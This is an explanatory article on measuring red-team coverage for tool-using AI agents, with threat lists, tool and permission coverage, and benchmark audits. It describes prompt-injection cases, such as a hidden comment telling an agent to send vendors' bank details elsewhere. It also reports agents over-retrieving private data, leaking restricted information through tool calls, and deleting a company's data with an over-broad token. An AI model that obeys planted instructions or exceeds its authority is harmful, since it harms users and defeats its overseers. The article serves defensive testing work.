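# Coverage metrics for red-teaming of tool-using AI agents

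## What coverage means when the system under test is an agent

Coverage metrics for red-teaming measure how much of an AI system's possible behaviour its testers have examined. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in harmful ways before someone else does or it fails by accident. The systems here are agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, a browser or a payment service over several steps. Even an agent with a few tools can do far more than anyone has time to test. Software engineers have long handled a similar problem by reporting the share of a program's lines that their tests execute. An agent has no equivalent set of lines, so researchers have proposed measuring coverage against other things, such as published lists of threats, the agent's tools, and the sequences in which it can use them. Little public information is available on any of this. Of the 30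 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only four came with safety evaluations specific to the agent.

### Agents and the tests that people run on them

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's operation as a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the tool calls, passes the results back and may pause the loop for human approval. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) complain in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that papers use the word "agent" inconsistently, some for one model with tools and others for a whole team of models. The loop matters for testing because each tool result feeds into the next decision, so a run can reach situations that no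 tester wrote down. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order.

This example uses an invented office assistant and invented figures. The assistant has four reading tools (search mail, read mail, read calendar, search files) and four acting tools (send mail, create event, share file, pay invoice). Its testers have run it 40 times and recorded a trajectory each time. In one trajectory, the user asks the assistant to settle whatever is due before tomorrow's meetings, and it reads the calendar, searches the mail, reads a supplier's message and pays an invoice.

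An attacker might also get in through the supplier's message. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect what it does. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check the vendors listed in a document against a database. The document contains a comment, invisible to a human reader, with instructions to pull the vendors' bank details and email them to an outside address. The model receives the request and the planted comment as one stream of text, and the user sees only a completed checklist.

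A test of this kind has a few fixed parts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 464 participants, in which each scenario had a harmless user task, a place for the injection, a target harmful action and criteria for success. *GreyZone* (2026) uses terms from security testing: the attack objective is the violation to induce, the attack surface is the content or interface the attacker can reach, and the payload is the hostile input. For the office assistant, the objective might be a payment to the wrong account, the surface an incoming email, and the payload a sentence announcing new bank details.

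The success criterion needs care because the assistant also has legitimate reasons to pay invoices. Shaw scored the same 258 attack runs two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted, but 1.2% when the call also had to include the attacker's arguments, such as the outside address.

Some tests involve no attacker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that tricking a company's assistant into sending out confidential data is a poor test of whether the assistant might destroy infrastructure on its own while serving an ordinary user.

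### What a success rate leaves open

Most red-team reports give an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produced the intended harmful action. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this rate as an estimate that is meaningful only relative to a threat model. In their usage, a threat model consists of a distribution of attack goals, a definition of success and a set of conditions on the attacker. Their main example is chat models, but the argument applies to agents with little change.

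*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on a 2024 model. The strongest attack already in the test suite worked 11% of the time. After red-teamers wrote new attacks for that model, the strongest worked 81% of the time. Results for newer models also vary between settings. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while the breach rate in a graphical environment without safeguards reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a separate benchmark. How far the zero result extends to other websites depends on how well the 129 scenarios represent those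 sites, which the rate alone doesn't show.

Even a large number of tests can leave coverage narrow. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed drew 271,588 attempts on only 41 scenarios, an average of more than 6,000 each. Attackers can also keep finding the same vulnerabilities. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites two versions of an automated attacker from *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026). The version that only refined what it had already found succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the version that only looked for new ones succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

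Repetitive attacks can be less useful for training defences. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on the output of two attack tools. The larger set, with 7,132 working attacks compared with 4,282, produced the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. The clearest comparison used only 40 tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

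### A fraction with three choices in it

Coverage is the share of a stated set of items that testing touched. In its general form:

coverage = (total weight of the items touched) ÷ (total weight of all items in the set)

If every item has the same weight, coverage is the number of items touched divided by the number of items in the set. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding beforehand which set to use, what counts as touching an item, and how much weight each item gets.

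The choice of set alone can change the coverage figure substantially. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose first 500 successful samples included all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies, so coverage of either list was 100%. Pairing each category with each strategy gives 108 combinations, and the same samples included a little over 95 of them in one group of tests and a little over 65 in the other. Coverage of the pairs was therefore roughly 88% and 60%, if all 108 make sense as attacks.

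*AgentAssay* (2026) uses a simple rule for what counts as touching a tool: the agent must invoke it at least once during testing. Tool coverage is the number of tools invoked divided by the number available. The paper acknowledges that one call with a trivial input counts as much as many varied calls, so the office assistant's payment tool is covered once the assistant has paid one legitimate invoice. A stricter team might require a run in which someone tried to misdirect the money.

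Most reports weight all tasks equally without comment. CAISI averaged attack success over five harmful tasks and got 57%. That average gave sending an innocuous email to a stranger the same weight as mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

The office assistant shows how weights affect coverage. Suppose its testers work from a list of ten threats, also invented, and have tested seven. With equal weights, coverage is 70%. If two of the three untested threats involve payments and the team gives each a weight of 3, leaving every other threat at 1, the covered weight is still 7 but the total is 14, so coverage drops to 50%. The team has to choose the weights by judging harm, since no formula gives the right ones, and readers can dispute those choices only if the team publishes them.

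### Attempted, reached and failed

Three rules for "touched" come up so often that they deserve separate names. Attempted coverage is the share of items for which the team wrote and ran at least one test. Reached coverage is the share for which the log shows that the agent actually met the situation. Failure coverage is the share in which the team found at least one failure. For the office assistant, the ten threats divide as follows (all figures invented):

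| What happened | Threats |
|---|---|
| The team ran no test | 3 |
| The team ran a test, but the assistant never met the situation | 2 |
| The assistant met the situation and the team found no failure | 2 |
| The team found at least one failure | 3 |

Coverage over the same 40 trajectories is therefore 70% (attempted), 50% (reached) or 30% (failure). All three figures are correct, so a report that gives one of them as "coverage" without saying which kind is close to useless.

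A test can easily fail to put the agent in the situation it is meant to test. For example, testers may plant an instruction in a shared file, but the agent finds what it needs in the mail and never opens the file. Shaw audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 payloads never got into the agent's environment, because the software placed a payload only when a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases. The software gave no error message, and all 43 runs counted as attack trials. After the fault and the scoring were repaired, one small model that had previously scored a 62.8% attack success rate encountered the planted text in 41 of 43 runs and never obeyed it. This is evidence of resistance, but only to those particular fixed payloads.

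Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, shows how an agent can appear to resist a payload it never reached. He placed a payload in the result of an agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, with 20 runs at each position. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs at the first position, 20% at the second, and none at the fourth or fifth. But the tasks needed only three calls, and 19 of the 20 runs at the fifth position ended before the agent reached the payload. At the second position, 13 runs ended too early. Among runs that did reach the payload, the agent obeyed it in 12 of 18 (67%) at the first position and four of seven (57%) at the second, and with so few runs that difference may be due to chance. The model was an old one, GPT-4o-mini, but the same misreading could arise with any model.

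"Reached" needs a definition. In the 14,560 runs of *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), the attack fully succeeded in 5.6%, and in a further 21.6% hostile content was delivered to the model without producing even partial compliance or an explicit refusal. A team could count a situation as reached once the content is delivered, or only once the agent engages with it. *ANGLER* (2026) reports that web agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of tests and completed the harmful task in 17.1%. Delivery is probably the better threshold for reached coverage, since an agent that reads an instruction and ignores it has still encountered the situation.

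Unlike the other two, failure coverage depends on the agent as much as on the testers. An agent with a low attack success rate can still fail in many scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report both measures for models that are now about a year old. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. The gap was much narrower for scenarios with at least one successful attack, with 13 of 37 (35.1%) for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

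Damianakis and Psounis apply the same kind of count to attackers. They count how many attack techniques each attacker can make work against the same agent, so a high figure indicates a stronger attacker. When a single team tests a single agent, a low figure could mean that the agent is secure or that the tests are weak. Attempted and reached coverage help to distinguish these cases, but not completely. He and colleagues label routes through the agent as untested, blocked or supported by evidence, and they do not treat a failed attack as proof of security. This caution is reasonable, because the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. A threat that the office assistant resisted in a single attempt may well belong in the bottom row of the table.

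The three figures may not shrink in that order. A test aimed at the mail tools might lead the assistant to share a private file, which is a failure on a threat nobody had attempted. A team has to decide beforehand whether to count accidental failures like this.

### How large the set can get

An assistant that makes five calls with eight tools has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of tools. If each of the 40 trajectories contained exactly five calls and no two used the same sequence, the testers would have seen about 0.12% of the possible sequences. The total grows when the contents of each call are included. If the send-mail tool can choose among 50 recipients, each step has 57 options instead of 8, which makes more than 600 million sequences. The text the assistant reads multiplies the possibilities again. For a browser agent, Anthropic counts every webpage, embedded document, advertisement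 and script as a possible carrier of hostile instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists efficient coverage of the "enormous space of possible natural language attacks" among the unsolved problems.

Most of those sequences, such as reading the calendar five times in a row, are harmless and of no interest. Statistical methods can estimate how many sequences remain unseen, but testers need a threat model to decide which ones to test. CSET describes a threat model as an account of the system, its vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. Its example, which is close to the office assistant, is a company's AI assistant that can read and send email and see private data, and that faces outsiders who hide instructions in messages. The threat model determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harm. OWASP AI Exchange's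 *AI security testing*, a guide for security testers, recommends listing every tool, data source and external input and setting minimum coverage criteria before testing begins. It also says that "coverage gaps are findings", so testers should report the threat categories they left out.

If the attacker is an outsider who can only send mail to the office assistant's user, the routes that matter run from the two mail-reading tools to the four acting tools. That makes eight pairs, and 40 trajectories could cover each of them five times. This small set omits any failure outside the threat model. A team could cover all eight pairs and never learn that the assistant sometimes pays a legitimate invoice twice, since that failure needs no attacker.

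## How much of a threat list was tested

A team that writes its own threat model will miss any threat it doesn't think of, such as the office assistant's double payments. Published threat lists partly fix this, because outsiders chose the items. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes several for AI systems. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated December 2025, includes goal hijacking (redirecting what the agent is trying to do), tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution, memory or context poisoning, and exploiting people's trust in the agent.

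### From a list to a percentage

To calculate coverage, the team chooses a threat list, assigns each test to the items it exercises, and counts the items with at least one test. The team needs rules for deciding which items a test exercises.

Attempted coverage depends on how testers count trajectories that fit more than one threat. If an email with false bank details leads the office assistant to pay the wrong account, that is goal hijacking and arguably also tool misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant's 40 trajectories cover four of OWASP's ten agentic items (40%) if each counts only towards its main item. The same trajectories might cover six (60%) if each counts towards every item it fits. Assigning an attack to several categories is common. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) maps its own attacks onto two OWASP lists and assigns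 some kinds of attack to as many as four categories.

The same paper counts a category as represented if at least one of its attack types belongs to that category, and warns that this doesn't mean every variant is covered. By this rule, it represents 11 of 25 categories, or 44%. For three more, its attacks cover only the part that an operating system can observe. Including those three would raise the figure to 56%.

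Some items may not apply. The office assistant can't run code, so its testers could reasonably drop unexpected code execution and report four items out of nine (44%) instead of four out of ten. They should choose which items to drop before testing and publish what they dropped, because otherwise the easiest way to raise coverage is to declare the untested items irrelevant.

### One taxonomy, three scores

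Ant Group's SingGuard Team (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, describes a filter that inspects the text going into and coming out of an agent. The team built it around a much finer list than OWASP's, with seven broad domains divided into 28 risks and then into 185 variants. It also checked how many items on three OWASP lists this taxonomy covers:

| OWASP list | Items covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
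| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Every row uses the same taxonomy. The team left out threats that appear only over several turns or between several agents, because the filter examines one message at a time. OWASP's agentic lists contain more of these threats. A company that wanted a flattering number could quote the 80%, which was measured against the list least specific to agents.

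Lists also change between versions. The second list in the table had 15 threats in version 1.0, which the kernel-level paper used, and 17 in version 1.1. The eight threats that the SingGuard taxonomy covers are all numbered between 1 and 15, so if OWASP kept the numbering, the taxonomy would cover 8 of the 15 threats in the older version, or 53%. A coverage figure should therefore name both the list and its version.

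A finer list makes it harder to earn a high score with a few tests, but it doesn't ensure that each item is tested many times. The SingGuard team wrote test samples for all 185 of its variants, so coverage of its own list is 100%. It then adapted 3,435 samples from five public datasets on agent security. These cover all five domains that concern requests to the agent, also 100%, but only two samples involve resource abuse, meaning requests that make an agent waste computing power. A team can guard against such thin testing by requiring a minimum number of tests per item or by reporting the number beside each one.

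### Counting cells and counting attack types

The choice of weights can matter even more than the choice of list. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) audited public benchmarks against a list drawn from 932 research papers. The researchers used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks and merged these into 2,521 distinct attacks. Without merging, they would have counted many attacks repeatedly, since one well-known method appeared under 29 names. They sorted the attacks into a tree with 507 end points, called leaves, each of which is a type of attack. Published attacks populate 401 of the leaves. The researchers added the other 106 from the security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats.

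They also placed every leaf in a grid, with four attacker goals as rows and six techniques as columns. The grid shows how many leaves are in each cell and which cells the audited benchmarks test.

| Attacker's goal | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
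| Unauthorised action | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Data theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

All the marks come from three benchmarks. HarmBench tests whether chat models produce harmful text, and it covers four cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection against agents with tools, and they cover the same two cells in the indirect-injection column. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two, although the paper says that none of the three overlap. A cell counts as fully tested if a benchmark has at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly tested if a benchmark has one to four methods for it. Three more benchmarks for chat models added no new cells.

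The benchmarks cover 6 of 24 cells, or 25%, if each cell counts equally. The covered cells contain 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of the 507 leaves, or about 80%. This second figure is the weighted fraction from the previous section, with each cell weighted by the number of attack types in it. The two figures differ so much because 377 of the 507 leaves are in the top row, where all of HarmBench's tests fall. The data-theft cell under indirect injection is covered but contains no leaves, so it adds one cell to the first count and nothing to the second.

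Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells. They argue that weighting by leaves confuses how much a threat has been studied with how important it is, and that service disruption has only 27 leaves because few people have studied it. This is a good objection to the 80% figure. Another is that the figure includes every attack type in a cell with some testing, whether or not anyone tested that type. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, but its four cells contain 364 types.

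But weighting every cell equally is also a judgement. Attacks on a model's internals have four cells in the grid, so they get four times as much weight as injections that trigger unauthorised actions, which have one. Yet many teams rent a model and don't expose its internals to attackers.

If a team that rents its model drops the column, the benchmarks cover 6 of 20 cells (30%). With all 24 cells kept and only fully tested cells counted as covered, they cover 4 cells (17%) and 278 of 507 leaves (55%). The two benchmarks that test agents cover 2 of the 24 cells (8%).

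The bottom row is empty because a benchmark that judges only the content of an answer can miss service disruption. One published attack made models generate up to 46 times as much text while their answers stayed correct. Testing for service disruption therefore requires logs of cost and delay. If a hostile email made the office assistant run hundreds of pointless file searches, its testers would notice only if they counted the searches.

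### What happens when a category is split

Any threat list has to stop subdividing at some level. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, 60 of the leaves are catch-alls with ten or more distinct techniques each, and the largest has 126. Splitting a leaf inside a tested cell doesn't change the count of 6 tested cells out of 24, but splitting a row or column does.

The paper says that such a split can only lower the percentage. That is wrong when the tests reach every part of the divided category. Suppose someone splits the indirect-injection column into injections by email and injections by web page, which makes a grid of 28 cells. If the benchmarks test both kinds for both goals, they now cover 8 of 28 cells (29%), up from 25%. If they test only one kind, they cover 6 of 28 (21%). In general, if tests cover c of n items, and someone splits one covered item into k parts of which the tests cover j, then:

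new coverage = (c − 1 + j) ÷ (n − 1 + k)

The office assistant's testers attempted seven of ten threats, or 70% (these figures are also invented). Splitting one untested payment threat into three lowers attempted coverage to 7 of 12, or 58%. Splitting a tested threat into three parts, all covered by the existing tests, raises it to 9 of 12, or 75%. If each part instead counts as a third of a threat, coverage stays at 70% in both cases. It then falls only if the split exposes a gap in the testing. For example, if the tests cover only one of the three parts of a tested threat, coverage falls to 6⅓ of 10, or 63%.

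Tests are also harder to classify consistently when the categories are finer. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks for Iyer and colleagues chose the same cell 86% of the time but the same leaf only 70%. Two teams with identical tests could therefore report different coverage of the same detailed list.

### Nine benchmarks for one risk

Coverage of a list can also describe a whole field. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 40 benchmarks with ten categories of risk. They marked each category as a benchmark's primary target, a secondary one, or absent. The numbers of benchmarks with each risk as a primary target were:

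| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Tool misuse | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Effects on the environment | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

Nine of the ten categories have at least one benchmark, so coverage is 90%. The tenth, robustness, is a secondary target of seven benchmarks, and counting those raises coverage to 100%. The first author alone made the initial assignments of benchmarks to categories. Language models then checked them for mistakes, but the paper rightly doesn't treat the models' agreement as a substitute for a second human coder.

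The nine multi-agent benchmarks share restrictions that limit their coverage, even though multi-agent risk looks like the field's best covered. They address varied subjects, including collusion, fraud and leaks of private information, but all run in sandboxes and give the agents only a fixed, limited set of tools. Six measure only unsafe behaviour and don't check whether the agents still do useful work, so a system that refused every request would get a perfect score on them. None tests agents with open-ended authority in a more realistic environment, and Li and colleagues found no benchmark for failures that cascade from one agent to another in real deployments. For a company about to connect several agents to its live systems, these benchmarks provide much less evidence than nine with varied restrictions would.

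Other categories have similar gaps. The benchmarks for effects on the environment mostly involve robots in simulated households, so they are of little use to the office assistant's testers. The memory benchmarks focus on attacks, and none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long history.

Two tests of the same item on a threat list can give opposite results. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test for prompt injection. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack success rate was 100% on AgentDojo and zero on InjecAgent. A scoring error may explain the 100%, since attackers in the competition described earlier succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to real vulnerability, partly because models rank similarly across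 most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but a scoring error that affected every workplace would also produce similar rankings. Whatever the explanation, a checklist that records only whether prompt injection was tested would not show that the two benchmarks disagree.

### When the items are covered only on paper

Some published coverage figures don't measure testing. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. To build the list, they asked a generative model for possible threats and had a specialist review the roughly 1,700 candidates it produced.

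The guidance from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. That figure counts every threat with a score of 2 or 3, or about 126 of the 193. Only 28 threats (14.5%) received a 3. The abstract's claim that no framework covers a majority of any single threat category must use a stricter definition of coverage, because a framework that covered at most half of each category couldn't cover 65.3% of the whole list.

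These scores can help a team choose which guidance to follow, but they don't measure how much of the threat list the team has tested. The office assistant's developers could adopt the highest-scoring framework in full and still have an attempted coverage of zero.

### Grids that record how far an attack got

A grid can also guide the search for failures. *T-MAP* (2026) describes an automated attacker that works through eight categories of risk and eight styles of attack, which make 64 cells. For each cell it keeps the most successful prompt found so far. It writes new prompts by studying what worked in other cells and which sequences of tool calls succeeded, then runs them against the agent. A language model assigns each resulting trajectory to one of four levels:

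- **Refused:** the agent makes no tool calls.
- **Error:** the agent makes tool calls, but they fail for technical reasons.
- **Weak success:** the agent carries out part of the harmful task.
- **Realised:** the agent completes the harm.

The second level is useful because a failed call doesn't show that the agent was safe. If the office assistant tries to send a private file to an attacker but the mail server is down, it has still obeyed the malicious instruction.

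The experiments compared five attack methods in five environments, including email, a browser and a file system, with GPT-5-mini as the agent's model. Since each method kept one prompt per cell, the results can be read as coverage of the 64 cells, averaged over the environments:

| Method | Cells not refused | Cells with completed harm | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 12.2% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
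| Repeated new prompts | 36.9% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within a cell | 49.7% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Evolution without trajectory analysis | 76.9% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 87.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

Attempted coverage was 100% for every method, because each had a prompt in every cell. Failure coverage, the share of cells with completed harm, separates the methods far better. It also separates the two strongest methods better than the refusal column does, because the evolutionary method without trajectory analysis often got the agent to start a harmful task but not to finish it.

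Even a count of the cells where the agent completed the harm may overstate variety, as the last column shows. T-MAP succeeded in about 37 cells per environment, but with only about 22 distinct sequences of tool calls. Different risks and styles on the grid sometimes led the agent to take much the same actions. *T-MAP* cautions that coverage of the grid isn't a definitive measure of diversity.

### Comparing attackers fairly

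*AutoPI*, by Damianakis and Psounis, counts the techniques that worked. Dividing that count by the number of techniques on the list gives failure coverage. The count tends to rise with the number of successful attacks, so comparing attackers requires samples of equal size.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attacker A succeeds 20 times against the office assistant, 17 times with one technique and once each with three others. Attacker B succeeds five times with three techniques. A has the higher raw count, four to three. To compare them fairly, one can calculate how many techniques a random sample of five of A's successes would contain on average. If A has N successes in total, nᵢ of them with technique i, then for a sample of size m:

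expected techniques = Σᵢ [1 − C(N − nᵢ, m) ÷ C(N, m)]

C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m successes from N, so each term is the probability that technique i appears in the sample. The common technique is certain to appear, and each of the other three has a 5 in 20 chance. The expected number of techniques is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, below B's three. Attacker B finds more variety for the same number of successes, although how many techniques it would find with 20 successes is unknown.

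Even with equal samples, coverage can be circular. If an attacker generates prompts from a list of techniques and coverage is measured against the same list, high coverage may show only that the attacker followed its instructions. T-MAP writes each prompt for a particular cell and stores it there, and it uses the same language model to write the prompts and judge whether they succeed. Counting distinct tool sequences is a partial check, because they come from the agent's actions rather than the grid's labels. A stronger check would be to have someone relabel the successful attacks without seeing the original labels, using a list that wasn't used to generate them.

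The SingGuard team built the taxonomy, the training data and two of its three test sets itself, and it acknowledges the same risk. Its largest filter had an F1 score of 97.0% on the team's own test set of requests to agents and 91.3% on the samples adapted from other researchers' datasets. F1 penalises both missed threats and false alarms. Harder samples may explain some of the gap, but the lower figure is the better guide to threats that the team didn't write.

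## Which tools and permissions were tested

An agent can call only the tools its developers have connected, so tool coverage, the share of those tools that the agent called during testing, is easy to calculate. Suppose the office assistant's testers count a tool as covered only if the assistant called it in a trajectory that contained an attack. By this rule, the 40 trajectories cover six of its eight tools, or 75% (all figures for the assistant are invented). The two uncovered tools, share file and pay invoice, are among the four acting tools, which can change something outside the assistant, so coverage of acting tools is only 50%. The overall figure is higher because it includes the reading tools, but nobody has attacked the tools that could give away documents or money. Under the looser rule in *AgentAssay*, the ordinary run in which the assistant paid a supplier would also count, raising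 coverage to seven of eight tools (88%).

Testers can easily raise tool coverage by writing requests that need unused tools, and a capable agent soon reaches 100%. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, the agent called every expected tool for every category of attack. *SIR-Bench* made tool coverage an optional metric because it no longer distinguished good investigations from bad ones.

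### What a list of names leaves out

Tool coverage depends only on the names of the tools that the agent called. *One Step at a Time* (2026) describes the limits of a similar measure, which compares those names with the names of the tools that a task requires. On that measure, an agent scores 100% even if it calls the required tools in the wrong order, passes them the wrong arguments, ignores their results or calls extra tools. If a task requires no tools, the agent automatically scores 100%.

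AgentAssay has a second measure, boundary coverage, that partly accounts for arguments. For each parameter of each tool, testers identify boundaries, which are the smallest and largest possible values or representative extremes such as an empty list or a very long string. A boundary counts as tested once the agent has called the tool with a value at or near it. Boundary coverage is the fraction of boundaries tested.

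Three of the office assistant's parameters are the number of people who receive an email (1 to 50), the number of guests at an event (0 to 200) and the amount of a payment (€0.01 to €10,000). If the assistant has emailed one person and created an event with no guests, but has made no calls near the other extremes, its coverage depends on how extremes are counted. Coverage is two of six (33%) if each extreme counts separately, and two of three parameters (67%) if a test at either end is enough. AgentAssay's definition puts both extremes in a single boundary and doesn't settle which count is right.

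Tests at the extremes can expose missing limits, for example when a payment tool accepts any amount. But they can miss an attack that changes the bank details on an €840 invoice, because the amount is well within the range and an account number has no meaningful smallest or largest value. There is also little evidence on how useful boundary coverage is. AgentAssay reports no figures for it from its 7,605 trials, which didn't include adversarial settings.

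Another option is to write constraints on the arguments for each task. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) scores how many of a task's requirements an agent met, at three levels of strictness. At the lowest level, a valid call has to return a non-empty response without an error. The next level adds the constraints on the arguments, and the strictest also checks the references. For the office assistant, a constraint could fix the payee and the amount, so a misdirected payment would fail. Someone has to write the constraints for every task beforehand. A requirement also counts only once the user has asked for it, so a payment that nobody requested wouldn't affect the score.

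An agent can call a tool with correct arguments and still retrieve more data than it needs. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in eight areas that involve private data, and all seven retrieved significantly more than the user's request authorised, even though nobody was attacking them. Retrieving too much can also raise tool coverage. If the user asks the office assistant when a meeting starts and it searches the files as well as the calendar, the unnecessary search covers another tool.

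An agent may also be allowed to read some data but not to pass it on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes calls that fit a tool's required format from calls the agent is authorized to make, given the task, purpose and destination. In its synthetic tests, agents violated an explicit policy by putting information into tool calls in 40 of 90 restricted sessions. Each of those calls could have been a valid use of a tool the agent was allowed to call.

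The credentials used for a call also matter. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted much of PocketOS's data from the previous three months, using an access token for the company's hosting provider, Railway. The founder says he created the token only to add and remove web domains, and had no warning that it could also delete stored data. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, replies that narrower tokens existed but that this one had access to the whole account. They disagree about how clear the choice was, but both describe a token with far more authority than its purpose required. A test that used this token to add a domain would have counted as covering the tool without revealing that the token could delete the company's data.

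Before testers can cover such differences in authority, they need a record of them. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose an inventory with fields for each agent's permissions, credentials, approval steps, types of data and external side effects. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to the entries, such as removing an approval step, and their software identified the type of every change. An inventory gives testers a more useful set of items to cover and shows which ones need retesting after an update, but it doesn't replace the tests. If the office assistant's four acting tools can each run with or without the user's approval, on public, internal or confidential data, the testers have 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 items to cover instead of four.

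### From permissions to test obligations

Developers of a multi-agent system can give each agent different tools. A permission matrix is a table showing which tools each agent may and may not call. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) turns this information into a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. An allowed edge joins an agent to a tool it may call, a restricted edge joins an agent to a tool it may not call, and a delegation edge joins an agent to another agent that can take over the task.

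Their software extracts the graph from a system's source code. It starts with the agent that receives the user's request and follows the delegation edges to find every agent that the request could reach. Each reachable agent becomes an obligation, meaning something that a test must produce evidence of. So does each edge that starts from one. Four criteria then give the share of obligations that the tests met:

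- **C1, agents:** each reachable agent took part in at least one test.
- **C2, allowed tools:** each agent called each of its allowed tools.
- **C3, restricted tools:** for each forbidden pair of agent and tool, the log contains explicit evidence that the restriction came into play, such as a refusal, a block by the harness or an attempted call.
- **C4, delegations:** each possible handover between agents took place.

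C3 requires explicit evidence because an agent that was never tempted to make a forbidden call won't make one, and its log will look just like that of an agent that was tempted and refused.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh illustrate the method with a customer-service system for an airline. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to an agent that answers common questions or one that books seats. There are two tools:

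| Agent | Look up an answer | Change a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Questions | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Seat booking | Forbidden | Allowed |

The triage agent can delegate to either of the other two agents, and each can delegate back to it, so there are four delegations. The system has 13 obligations, one for each of its three agents, two allowed edges, four restricted edges and four delegations.

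The office assistant is a single agent that may call all eight of its tools. It scores 100% on C1 and 75% on C2, by the testers' earlier count. It also scores 100% on C3 and C4, which measure how fully restrictions were tested, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh treat a criterion with no obligations as satisfied. Since the assistant has no restrictions to test, "not applicable" would be more informative.

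Suppose the developers split the assistant into a reader with the four reading tools and an actor with the four acting tools, and let each delegate to the other. That makes 2 agents, 8 allowed edges, 8 restricted edges and 2 delegations, or 20 obligations. Testers can then check whether the reader tries to pay an invoice itself. But the reader could also pass false bank details to the actor, which would then pay the attacker, and every step in that attack would follow an allowed edge.

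A permission matrix also records little about how an agent uses its permissions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) considers four ways an agent can exceed its authority without any attacker: reading data outside the permitted set, using a forbidden tool, going beyond the objective, or continuing after its time is up. The matrix covers only the use of forbidden tools.

### Results from ten workflows

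Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten systems built with OpenAI's software kit for agents. For each obligation, a language model wrote a user request intended to produce the required evidence without naming the tool or agent. The software ran the request, checked the log and gave the model up to five attempts. One test aimed to make an assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking agent. The assistant answered the first three requests itself but handed over on the fourth, which offered the option of connecting to someone else.

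| Criterion | What the experiment counted | Result |
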